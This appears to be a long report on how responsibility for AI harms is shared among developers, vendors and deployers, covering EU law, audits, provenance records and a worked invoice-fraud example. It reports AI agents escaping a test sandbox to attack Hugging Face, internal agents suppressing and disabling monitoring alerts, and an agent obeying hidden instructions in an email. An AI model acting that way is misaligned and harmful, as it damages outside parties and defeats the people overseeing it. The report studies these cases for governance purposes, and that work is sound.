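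OpenAI's own directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told them the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. Altman's side of that conversation is less well documented, but a written record open to the directors of both companies would have quickly shown what had been approved.

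The board seems to have existed until at least October 2025, when an OpenAI presentation listed "DSB" among the company's internal governance bodies. The presentation doesn't spell out the abbreviation or describe what the body does.

In the same month the two companies agreed to create another joint mechanism, an independent expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Several commercial terms depended on the panel's decision, including how long OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft. The panel's role was therefore to settle a contractual question, and it had no power to decide whether a model was safe to release. In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress.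 This removed much of the panel's purpose, and it may no longer have a role.

Money depended on the panel's finding, but not on the safety board's, so neither company could go ahead and ask for approval later.

### What a joint body needs

A veto has to be enforced in the software as well as written down. In the payments case, the developer and the vendor could block a new model version from reaching live customers until both have entered an approval. Microsoft's engineers could run the Indian test because no such block stopped them. Either firm should be able to pause a release alone, but restarting it should require both, since a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken launch.

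The body also has to hear about every test that involves the public, however small. If the rule covered only "launches", each firm could avoid it by calling its next release an experiment. Members should see test results and failure rates from both sides, and any known disagreement among the staff who produced them. They also need a list of the versions running, taken from the systems themselves, so they do not have to wait for user complaints.

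Reviews need deadlines, or commercial pressure will undermine them. The limit might be ten working days for an ordinary update and two days for an urgent repair. If the deadline passes without a decision, the release should wait, because allowing it by default would reward a firm for sending its documents late. A delayed update may contain a fix for a security flaw, so the body should be able to approve the fix separately.

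When members cannot agree, they should send the question and their written objections to a named director at each company, and the release should stay on hold until the directors answer. Commercial partners may both want to launch, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a release is safe than it seems. An outside member with the right to report a serious concern to a regulator would help guard against partners agreeing too readily.

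Few firms could have such a body to themselves, because a developer with thousands of customers cannot sit on a board with each one, and a vendor with six employees would have nobody to send. Customers can instead negotiate as a group. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, had eight members work with Anthropic on EFS. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* records that they set out who should hold the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. The group had no veto, but it negotiated once for a whole industry, and smaller banks that are eligible for EFS can use the result without having taken part.

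## The view that outside rules and independent checks must fix responsibility

Contracts reflect bargaining power. A group of large banks could negotiate with Anthropic over who would hold their data, but a corner shop has to accept whatever terms the developer publishes. As a result, the firm best able to prevent a harm can often use a contract to avoid paying for that harm. People who want outside rules see this as a weakness in every plan that relies on contracts.

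### People who signed nothing

In the payments case, the building firm that lost £60,000 has a contract with the bank, but the genuine supplier, which is still waiting for its money, has a contract only with the building firm. If the building firm cannot afford to pay twice, the supplier goes unpaid because of a model it has never heard of. Reed and colleagues call someone in this position a "recipient", meaning someone who experiences what an AI system does but had no part in producing it. A recipient cannot ask for test results or a higher liability cap, because nobody is negotiating with it. The bank, the vendor and the developer could agree on a complete responsibility matrix that omits the supplier, and none of them would be worse off.

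A law can also remove a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic feared losing business over its data retention policy, which OpenAI did not copy. A rule binding both companies would have removed that worry. Legal requirements would also help small vendors. A vendor with six employees cannot persuade a developer to disclose how often the developer's model obeys hidden instructions, but it would not need to if the law required disclosure.

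Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible under the law and also hold its suppliers responsible, according to what each contributed to the risk, what it knew and what it could have prevented. This is probably the most defensible version of the view, but someone has to decide each firm's share of responsibility. If a court does this, its decision may come years after the money has gone.

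### What the EU AI Act makes firms share

The EU AI Act goes further than most laws in assigning duties along a supply chain, and it applies to firms outside Europe if people use their systems' output in the EU. It places the heaviest duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system, roughly the firm that markets it under its own name. In the payments case, that would be the vendor. The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education and credit assessment among the high-risk uses, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

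The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026, makes a later firm the provider of a system already on the market if the firm puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one.

Suppose the bank has customers in Ireland and lets the invoice agent decide which of them get personal loans. The agent's purpose now includes credit assessment, so the bank replaces the vendor as the provider of that particular system. The bank had expected to be responsible only for how it used the agent, but it would now have to do the risk management, testing and record-keeping that the Act requires of whoever puts a high-risk system on the market.

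The vendor must then help the bank. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes, where relevant, providing enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways of failing, and giving access for testing. This is close to what the bank lacked in the payments case, where it did not know the model's failure rate. But the vendor can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The exception is fair to a vendor that has honestly ruled out a use, but it takes only one sentence to invoke, so cautious vendors may routinely add that sentence to every product. A bank that went ahead anyway would take on all the duties without any right to the vendor's help.

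Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firms that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

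The Act does not say what an adequate agreement contains. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees some benefit in this, because firms can fit the terms to the case. He also warns that suppliers who cannot tell how much they must disclose may stop selling to high-risk customers such as hospitals. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have a stake in how much suppliers must share, supported or contributed to the series his paper belongs to. The worry is still reasonable, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises the general-purpose models, could reduce it by publishing the voluntary model contract terms that the Act allows it to write.

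The rule fits two common arrangements badly. A vendor that rents a model through a cloud host has a contract with the host but often none with the developer, so the firm that signs the agreement may not have the information. An agent may also use outside services. If the loan agent searches the web for an applicant's employer, the search company influences the result, but it has signed no agreement and may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. Schnurr leaves open whether the Act should exempt such services. A written agreement with every website an agent might visit seems impossible, so the vendor would do better to limit which sites the agent can use for loan decisions.

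The original payments agent probably falls outside Article 25. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. Paying a company's invoices is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The bank would therefore get better information under the Act about a loan decision than about a £60,000 transfer.

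### Documentation from model developers

Article 53 reaches further because it applies to developers of general-purpose models however customers use those models. A developer must keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and must give it to the AI Office on request (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that the developer must also give firms building on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, with an exception for some open-source models.

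In the payments case, this would help the vendor more than the bank. The vendor is entitled to the documentation because it builds a system on the model, while the bank only uses the finished product and would have to get the information through its contract with the vendor. A developer might also satisfy the rule by writing that the model "may follow instructions contained in documents". That is true, but the bank could not learn from it whether this happens once in 10,000 emails or once in 200.

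The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that firms that modify a general-purpose model do not automatically take on all the obligations of its provider. This is sensible for small changes, since a vendor that adapts a model could not document training it never saw. But fine-tuning the model to follow instructions more readily might make it worse at ignoring hidden ones, and only the vendor could measure that.

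The dates differ because a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table also includes the EU's new product liability law, which is separate from the AI Act.

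| Rule | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models document them for the AI Office and for firms that build on them | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 25, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit assessment | Suppliers help the firm that has the provider's duties | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 25, for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
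| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products and components compensate people they injure | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Even when all of this applies, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure can solve the problem of divided responsibility. A document describes the model at one moment, while an agent may use new tools and behave differently the next day. National authorities and the AI Office also share enforcement, which could slow a response, and governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. For now, a bank that wants failure rates has to negotiate for them.

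### The Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injured people. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if the injured person cannot show that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product and it made the whole product defective.

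In Brown's example, a hospital's scanning tool relies on another company's speech model. If that model transcribes "urgent" as "not urgent" and a patient's cancer spreads, the patient could claim against the tool's maker, the speech company or both. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either one without tracing the fault to its source, and the two companies then have to settle their shares between themselves.

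The speech company has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished tool. It might show that the tool's maker had removed the screen on which doctors checked their transcripts. This fits the division of control reasonably well, because the speech company could not have put the screen back. A company cannot use a contract term to escape what it owes the patient. But a liability cap between the two firms may still determine who bears the final cost, so a small toolmaker could pay the patient and recover very little from the speech company.

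Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, under the Directive, courts deciding whether a product was defective must also consider its ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. A manufacturer could not defend itself simply by arguing that the model had worked well on the day it was sold.

None of this would return the £60,000, because the Directive covers death and injury to people, damage to their property and the loss of their private data, but not a company's stolen money. It therefore helps someone hurt by a medical tool much more than a business that lost money to a payments agent.

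### The Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, later investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged messages to coordinate and about 700 carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was a recipient in Reed and colleagues' sense.

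On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it did so. Bonta's office called the hack of Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the suit also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs that its agents were getting out.

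California relies on two areas of law, neither of which requires a contract with OpenAI. Its Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that its agents entered other organisations' systems without permission. The state also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the possible harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

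IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the return of money gained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the orders would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

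The penalties alone might be small. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions when agents slipped out of OpenAI's control during testing. That figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

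A court might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled, which could produce a far larger sum. Even so, the orders and the claim on profits probably matter more to OpenAI. A court order would turn what OpenAI now describes as its own improvements into enforceable duties.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general on industry-wide standards. If other companies have the same problem, that is a good argument for a rule that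 covers all of them, but it does not refute the allegation that OpenAI's own test environment was inadequate. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

In October the state served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. Customers normally lack this power, and a vendor on standard terms can only ask. The case is also simpler than most supply-chain disputes because OpenAI both built the models and was responsible for testing them, so the state does not have to work out which of several firms had control. A win for California would therefore give little guidance on how to divide a loss between a developer, a vendor and a bank.

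### The bill on agents that hack

Existing American law may leave gaps in less clear-cut cases. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on an October panel for congressional staff and others, where lawyers thought that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law could all apply to AI agents. A negligence claim requires a duty of care and proof that breaching it caused the injury, and product liability requires a court to accept that the AI system is a product. The panellists expected more difficulty when several parties had modified an open-source model, or when nobody had intended what the agent did.

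The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October, would fill part of the gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill sets a different test for each kind of firm. A business that knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either.

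Under the developer's test, a company that had measured its agent's hacking skill could not claim ignorance, and the phrase "reason to know" would also cover a company that avoided measuring it. This partly answers Reed and colleagues' concern that heavier penalties encourage firms to monitor less. The test's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a reasonable safeguard, because a vague standard could lead developers to copy one another's precautions whether or not they work.

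The bill would probably not cover the payments case, because the bank had given the agent permission to edit the supplier's record. The agent misused its access but did not break into anything. A law about hacking leaves out many of the mistakes an agent can make with access its owner gave it.

Its prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing the day before the announcement at which Hawley argued that AI developers should meet the same liability standards as other manufacturers. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

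### Evaluators, auditors and board committees

Independent checks are meant to find problems while they can still be fixed, whereas lawsuits usually come after the damage. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed an accord at the White House that day covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028.

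The value of such a check depends on who appoints and pays the people doing it, what they see, and who can compel a change. If a commitment is voluntary, the company can decide all of this itself and change its mind later. The table compares a check the company controls with one it does not.

| | The company controls the check | An outside body controls the check |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The company picks the evaluator and can replace a critical one | A regulator assigns one from an approved list |
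| Payment | The evaluator depends on the company for its next contract | Developers pay into a common fund |
| Access | Selected results after testing ends | Live tests, logs and every reported loss of control |
| Power to compel | The evaluator gives advice, and the company may go ahead | A regulator can hold a release until the company fixes the fault |

An embedded evaluator's main advantage over an ordinary outside tester is access. The evaluator may hear about a failed test on the day it happens, although the contract between the company and the evaluator's organisation may still limit what the evaluator can publish. But a pledge to admit evaluators does not give them power to stop a test, so an evaluator who saw agents leaving an isolated environment would still have to persuade the company to act.

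The directors on a board committee can order a chief executive to delay a release, which no visiting evaluator can do. But the company pays them, and they mostly know what its managers tell them. One of OpenAI's directors had to ask for the paperwork to learn what the joint safety board had approved. The accord would be more useful if the external auditor reported directly to the board committee, because directors would then have information that managers had not selected.

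The accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Krishnan reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the phrase because companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Blumenthal may be slightly too pessimistic, because California is suing OpenAI partly over public statements about safety. A company that signed the accord, advertised its auditor and then ignored the auditor's findings might face a similar claim. That risk could lead companies to keep their promises or to promise less.

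A legal duty such as the one in Illinois is harder to abandon, because a company cannot withdraw from a statute. But requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent. The law has long required companies to have their accounts audited, and they generally choose and pay the auditor. Illinois's audits will be more useful if the law also protects auditors who report bad news and lets the state act on their reports.

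Access is also difficult in practice. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that agents now do so much so quickly that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The Associated Press adds that OpenAI said in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An evaluator who read only the company's alerts would miss those cases. A better check would be to plant a harmless forbidden action and see whether the monitor catches it.

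An evaluator at the developer would also miss the danger in the payments case, because it arose only when a vendor gave the model the power to edit account details. Reed and colleagues mention Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which provides for a check on the assembled product, in effect a driving test for self-driving cars. A general-purpose agent is harder to examine because nobody can list everything it might do, but a financial regulator could examine one task. The regulator could require any agent that moves money to pass a test with a thousand fraudulent emails, and to pass again after each change of model.

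### Whether more rules weaken control

The main objection to this view is that outside rules can leave a firm with more paperwork and less control. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) hypothesises that growing regulation can increase governance formalisation (visible structures such as committees, policies and audits) while reducing governance control (the actual ability to change or stop an AI system).

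He proposes four ways this could happen. A firm may divide authority among so many departments that none can decide. It may set up ethics committees that impress regulators but cannot veto anything. It may come to rely on outside suppliers for systems it still has to answer for. Finally, it may become too slow to act, which he calls authority paralysis.

In the payments case, suppose an alert arrives at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The security team wants to stop the agent. Compliance first wants to know whether the alert is a reportable incident, the legal department worries about breaking the vendor's contract, and the manager who owns the agent has gone home. Each department has a documented role, so the bank might pass an audit of its procedures, but the agent keeps paying invoices until Monday and the bank might lose the money.

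Frimpong does not test the hypothesis. He builds a theory from earlier research on organisations and presents its propositions as a guide for later studies, without claiming that inversion happens in every firm. His paper gives a reason to watch for the effect but does not estimate how common it is.

Regulation also doesn't seem to explain all of the mechanism. Renting a model is cheap, so the bank would depend on its vendor even if neither were regulated. Heavily regulated firms, such as banks and hospitals, also tend to be large and complicated, so a study that found slow decisions at those firms would have to separate the effect of the rules from that of size.

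A fair test of the hypothesis would measure control directly. Researchers could run the same unannounced drill at similar firms before and after a new rule takes effect, and time how long each firm takes to stop an agent. Slower responses as firms added committees would support the hypothesis, while faster responses would mean the rule had given someone the authority to act.

A rule that requires a firm to consult five departments spreads authority, but a rule can also concentrate it by requiring the firm to name one person who can switch off the agent. UK financial regulation already makes named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. A rule for the payments agent could follow that model, with one named person on duty at any hour who may stop the agent before explaining the decision to compliance.

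## Whether firms can see enough of each other's work

The person on duty at the bank can stop the agent only if somebody notices a fault, and the first sign may appear at another firm. All five views depend on information passing between firms. A developer needs to hear about a failure to correct it, a bank needs the model's failure rate to choose a sensible payment limit, and an auditor needs somebody to have kept a log.

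### Four kinds of record

Many developers publish a model card, a short version of their model documentation that describes what the model is for and where it tends to fail. A vendor might learn from the card that the model sometimes obeys text hidden in documents, but not how it behaves with tools the developer never tried. The developer also chooses which dangers to write about. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of model cards with recorded AI incidents, which found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

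Developers withhold training data and methods because competitors could copy them, and because the data may contain personal information. They also have a good reason not to publish the exact wording of emails that get the model to follow hidden instructions. None of this justifies withholding the failure rate. Knowing that the model follows one hidden instruction in 200 would not help a competitor build a better model, and would be very little help to a thief writing such an email.

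A bill of materials for AI lists a product's components and where each one came from. For the payments agent, it would list the model and its version, any data the vendor used to adapt it, the software libraries, the outside tools and the cloud host. Software firms already use such lists to find products that contain a faulty library. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. If the developer announced a fault in one version of its model, the bank could check within minutes whether any of its products used that version.

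The list does not show how the components behave together. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which every add-on skill passes its own safety review, but an agent that combines them breaks a regulation. The list also goes out of date when an agent picks new tools as it works. Privacy is a minor problem because the list contains no customer data, but a vendor may not want customers to learn how little of the product it built itself. The vendor could give the full list to a trusted third party that would disclose only whether the product contains a given component.

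A provenance record shows where something came from and what has happened to it since. For an agent, it can be a log to which every firm involved adds digitally signed entries. The signature, a code made with a secret key, lets others check who made an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. In the payments case, signed entries could settle whether the model's output called for the change or the vendor's code made it by mistake.

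However, a firm can sign a false entry or leave a step out. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, but not events that the software never recorded. The records also contain private emails and the vendor's standing instructions to the model, and the vendor may regard those instructions as a trade secret. The vendor can instead record a hash of the instructions, a short code that changes if anyone changes the text. The bank could then confirm that the instructions were the same before and after the theft, but it couldn't tell whether they were any good. If the customer holds the logs itself, the privacy problem is smaller, but the developer has less evidence.

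Firms use incident notices to warn each other about failures that have already happened. A useful notice includes the model version, the trigger and the fix, so that the vendor's nineteen other banks can protect themselves the same day. Notices don't cover failures that nobody noticed or that the firm decided were too small to report. Lawyers worry that a notice will read as an admission of fault, and a detailed one could show thieves how to exploit the flaw before every bank has fixed it. Legal reporting duties may not help the other banks. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public.

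### How much an outsider can trace

Some of this information is already public. The smaller version of Cen and colleagues' supply-chain map has 37,472 links, each with a date, a type and a one-sentence description. Two links together show ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, using OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's direct customer in that chain is Microsoft, so OpenAI might know little about what ByteDance does with the models.

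The links seem fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 at random against their sources and confirmed 45 in every detail. They could not check four because of problems such as deleted pages, and the last had the right firms but the wrong status. Coverage is a bigger weakness. About 80% of the links appear in only one document, so each of these would be missing if a journalist had skipped that story. A small vendor that sells to twenty banks might not appear, because this version drops organisations with fewer than three mentions.

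Even a complete map would give the bank only the names in a bill of materials, not model versions, test results or contract terms. Cen and colleagues also did not measure how far each firm can see along its own chain (its accountability horizon). A firm may know about private deals that the map omits, and may have missed a press release that the researchers found.

The map is more useful as evidence of concentration. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the relationships. Cen and colleagues also calculated a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each company's share of the relationships. By that measure, relationships among the 1,204 companies in the AI model part of the network are as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. For the 740 companies in chips and computing power, the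 equivalent number is about 18.

These figures count reported relationships rather than sales, and the search started from large model providers, so those providers may look more central than they are. But the researchers expect that weighting companies by revenue would show even more concentration.

Concentration among AI suppliers weakens a bank's bargaining position, but it also reduces the number of inspections needed. OpenAI is within two supply links of 852 organisations. If one inspector measured how often OpenAI's models follow hidden instructions, many of those organisations could use the result without having to negotiate for access.

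### What companies disclosed about 1,901 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues studied what companies tell the public about AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and used Anthropic's Claude models to label the type of harm and the firms involved. On a sample of 100, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's. They then examined filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, in which listed companies must describe risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

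Researchers often had difficulty establishing which firms were involved in an incident. In 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of AI misuse (45%), the records named neither a provider nor a deployer. Other records name one firm in the supply chain but not the next. In December 2018, a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The researchers could identify Amazon as the deployer, but the reports did not name the machine's maker.

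Two Claude models also labelled the same sample of incidents independently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was between 0.86 and 0.92 on who provided the system, but between 0.66 and 0.84 on who deployed it. The comparison rarely included firms that supplied a component, such as the underlying model. Including them would have added 53 incidents to the 1,901. That number probably understates their role, because the study covers only companies that file with the SEC. OpenAI does not, yet the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, Google's parent.

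| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Companies that had only deployed a system had warned of the relevant risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that had provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss the ways AI systems fail. They also suggest that providers can change a system without telling deployers. The bank faced the same problem when the developer updated its model.

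Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But many of the warnings are too vague to act on. Two AI models reread 94 incidents that the filings had covered, and each judged that the warning described the right kind of harm in 89 of them. Almost half of these matches, though, were general statements. One of Microsoft's, "AI algorithms may be flawed," is too vague for a bank to use in setting a payment limit.

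Filings are written for investors, so a company might leave something out of them and still warn its customers privately. The study therefore can't show what firms told each other, but it does show that other firms should not expect to learn much from public filings. For example, a £60,000 theft would not matter to a large developer's investors and would probably never appear in its filings.

### Who keeps the records inside a firm

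A firm can share only what its staff have written down. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI, published between 2019 and August 2025. Many of those published before 2023 found that teams kept no proper record of how they had designed and tested their systems, which made it harder to pass knowledge between teams, even within the same company.

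More recent studies describe regular documentation, sometimes by specialist staff. Some firms count documentation in performance reviews, and some keep internal databases of failures that users report. Such a database could contain what the bank needs, but the bank would benefit only if the firm chose or was required to share it.

The remaining problems would be worse between firms than within one. Teams in the same company follow different standards, often don't know who is responsible for documentation, and work with models that change faster than people can describe them. Some practitioners worry that documentation is turning into form-filling. A developer, a vendor and a bank have no common manager to settle these questions, so their contracts would have to name the person who keeps each record up to date.

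The evidence comes mostly from what practitioners told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may work at firms that take it more seriously than most. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft Research, though their account is unflattering to large technology companies. The trend towards better documentation is probably real, but the review can't show whether the documents are accurate or prevent harm.

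### Calculating responsibility from the records

Hu and colleagues want to use provenance records to calculate each firm's share of responsibility. They start with the firm's causal contribution, which is the difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(harm as events happened) − P(harm with the firm's decisions neutralised)

Everything else, including the firm's role, should stay the same as far as possible. For the cloud host, for example, the comparison would be with another ordinary host, not with no host at all. The host's contribution would then be about zero, because the theft would have happened on any server.

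Hu and colleagues next ask whether the firm should have foreseen this kind of harm. They judge this by what a reasonably informed firm in its position would have expected, so a firm cannot escape responsibility by avoiding tests. The firms that should have foreseen the harm then share responsibility in proportion to their contributions. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

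Suppose an investigator replays the thief's well-written email 100 times and the theft succeeds 80 times. The investigator then changes one firm's decision at a time. Assume that all three firms should have foreseen the danger and that no responsibility is left over for institutions.

| Change | Thefts in 100 replays | Contribution | Share | Part of the £60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | | | |
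| Developer trains a more resistant model | 20 | 0.60 | 30% | £18,000 |
| Vendor removes the power to edit account details | 0 | 0.80 | 40% | £24,000 |
| Bank holds first payments to new accounts | 20 | 0.60 | 30% | £18,000 |

The three contributions add up to 2.0, more than the 0.80 probability of the theft, because each firm alone could have prevented most of the thefts. Each firm's share is therefore its contribution divided by the total. The vendor's share is 0.80 ÷ 2.0 = 40%.

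Hu and colleagues further divide responsibility into dimensions that include law, morality, regulation and technical practice. They give each harm a grid with one row per firm and one column per dimension. Together, the grids form a three-dimensional table, which they call a responsibility tensor. If the agent had sent confidential records to a stranger, that harm would need its own grid, in which the power to edit account details would be irrelevant.

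To get a firm's overall share, the investigator multiplies its score in each dimension by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, with these scores:

| Firm | Regulation | Practice | Share with equal weights | Share with 80% on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 30% | 18% |
| Vendor | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% | 34% |
| Bank | 0.60 | 0.00 | 30% | 48% |

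With equal weights, the bank's share is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.00 = 30%, or £18,000. With 80% of the weight on regulation, it is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.00 = 48%, or £28,800. Changing the weights adds £10,800 to what the bank owes, without any new information about the theft.

### Who sets the weights

According to Hu and colleagues, the weights should reflect how much each dimension matters in the setting where the agent works, and firms should record them. That would stop a firm from inventing a convenient formula after a loss. But someone still has to choose the weights, and each firm knows in advance which ones would suit it. A developer with standard terms could publish weights that favour developers. A regulator could set them instead, but it would then be deciding who pays, much as a court does now.

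The weights are also hard to reconcile with the first half of the method. The replays gave the bank a 30% share, in proportion to its causal contribution. If changing the weights can raise that share to 48%, it is no longer in proportion. The investigator could adjust the scores to bring it back to 30%, but then the weights would have no effect on who pays.

The yes-or-no test of foresight can change what firms owe by just as much. If the vendor could not have foreseen the danger, it would owe nothing, and the developer and the bank would owe £30,000 each. If the general warning in the developer's documents counted as informing the vendor, the developer's share would fall to £18,000. A fairer test would give more weight to a warning that included a failure rate.

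### Causing a harm and being responsible for it

A firm's causal contribution is evidence of its responsibility, but a firm can be responsible even if it contributed nothing. Suppose the developer paid an evaluator to test the model with payment tools attached, and the evaluator skipped the test and reported a pass. If the developer would have released the model whatever the result, the evaluator's causal contribution is zero. But the evaluator still broke its promise, and most people would want it held accountable.

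The method also works poorly when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the vendor's agent had two ways to change an account number, one in the vendor's code and one in a tool from another supplier. Closing either route would leave the other open, so the replays would still produce 80 thefts. Both firms would score zero, although the thefts could not have happened without at least one of their faults. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down. An investigator could handle this by closing both routes together, but would first have to know that both existed.

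In terms of the four-part test, the contribution measures a firm's power to act, and the question about foresight covers its information. The calculation accounts for whether a task was the firm's job only through scores and weights that somebody assigns. The firms would therefore still need a responsibility matrix, and could use the calculation to divide a loss that no row of the matrix covers.

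The calculation may be more useful before a loss than after one. Hu and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, they could estimate causal contributions while agents were still running. If software detected that an instruction in an email was about to cause a payment, it could pause the agent so that a person could check. Rough estimates would be good enough for this, because a mistaken pause does far less harm than a wrong bill for £24,000.

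### When records are enough

Records are enough to settle disputes about which event came first or which version was running. They are easy to keep once the software produces them automatically. Firms could share most of them without exposing trade secrets, since a version number contains no information about how the developer trained the model.

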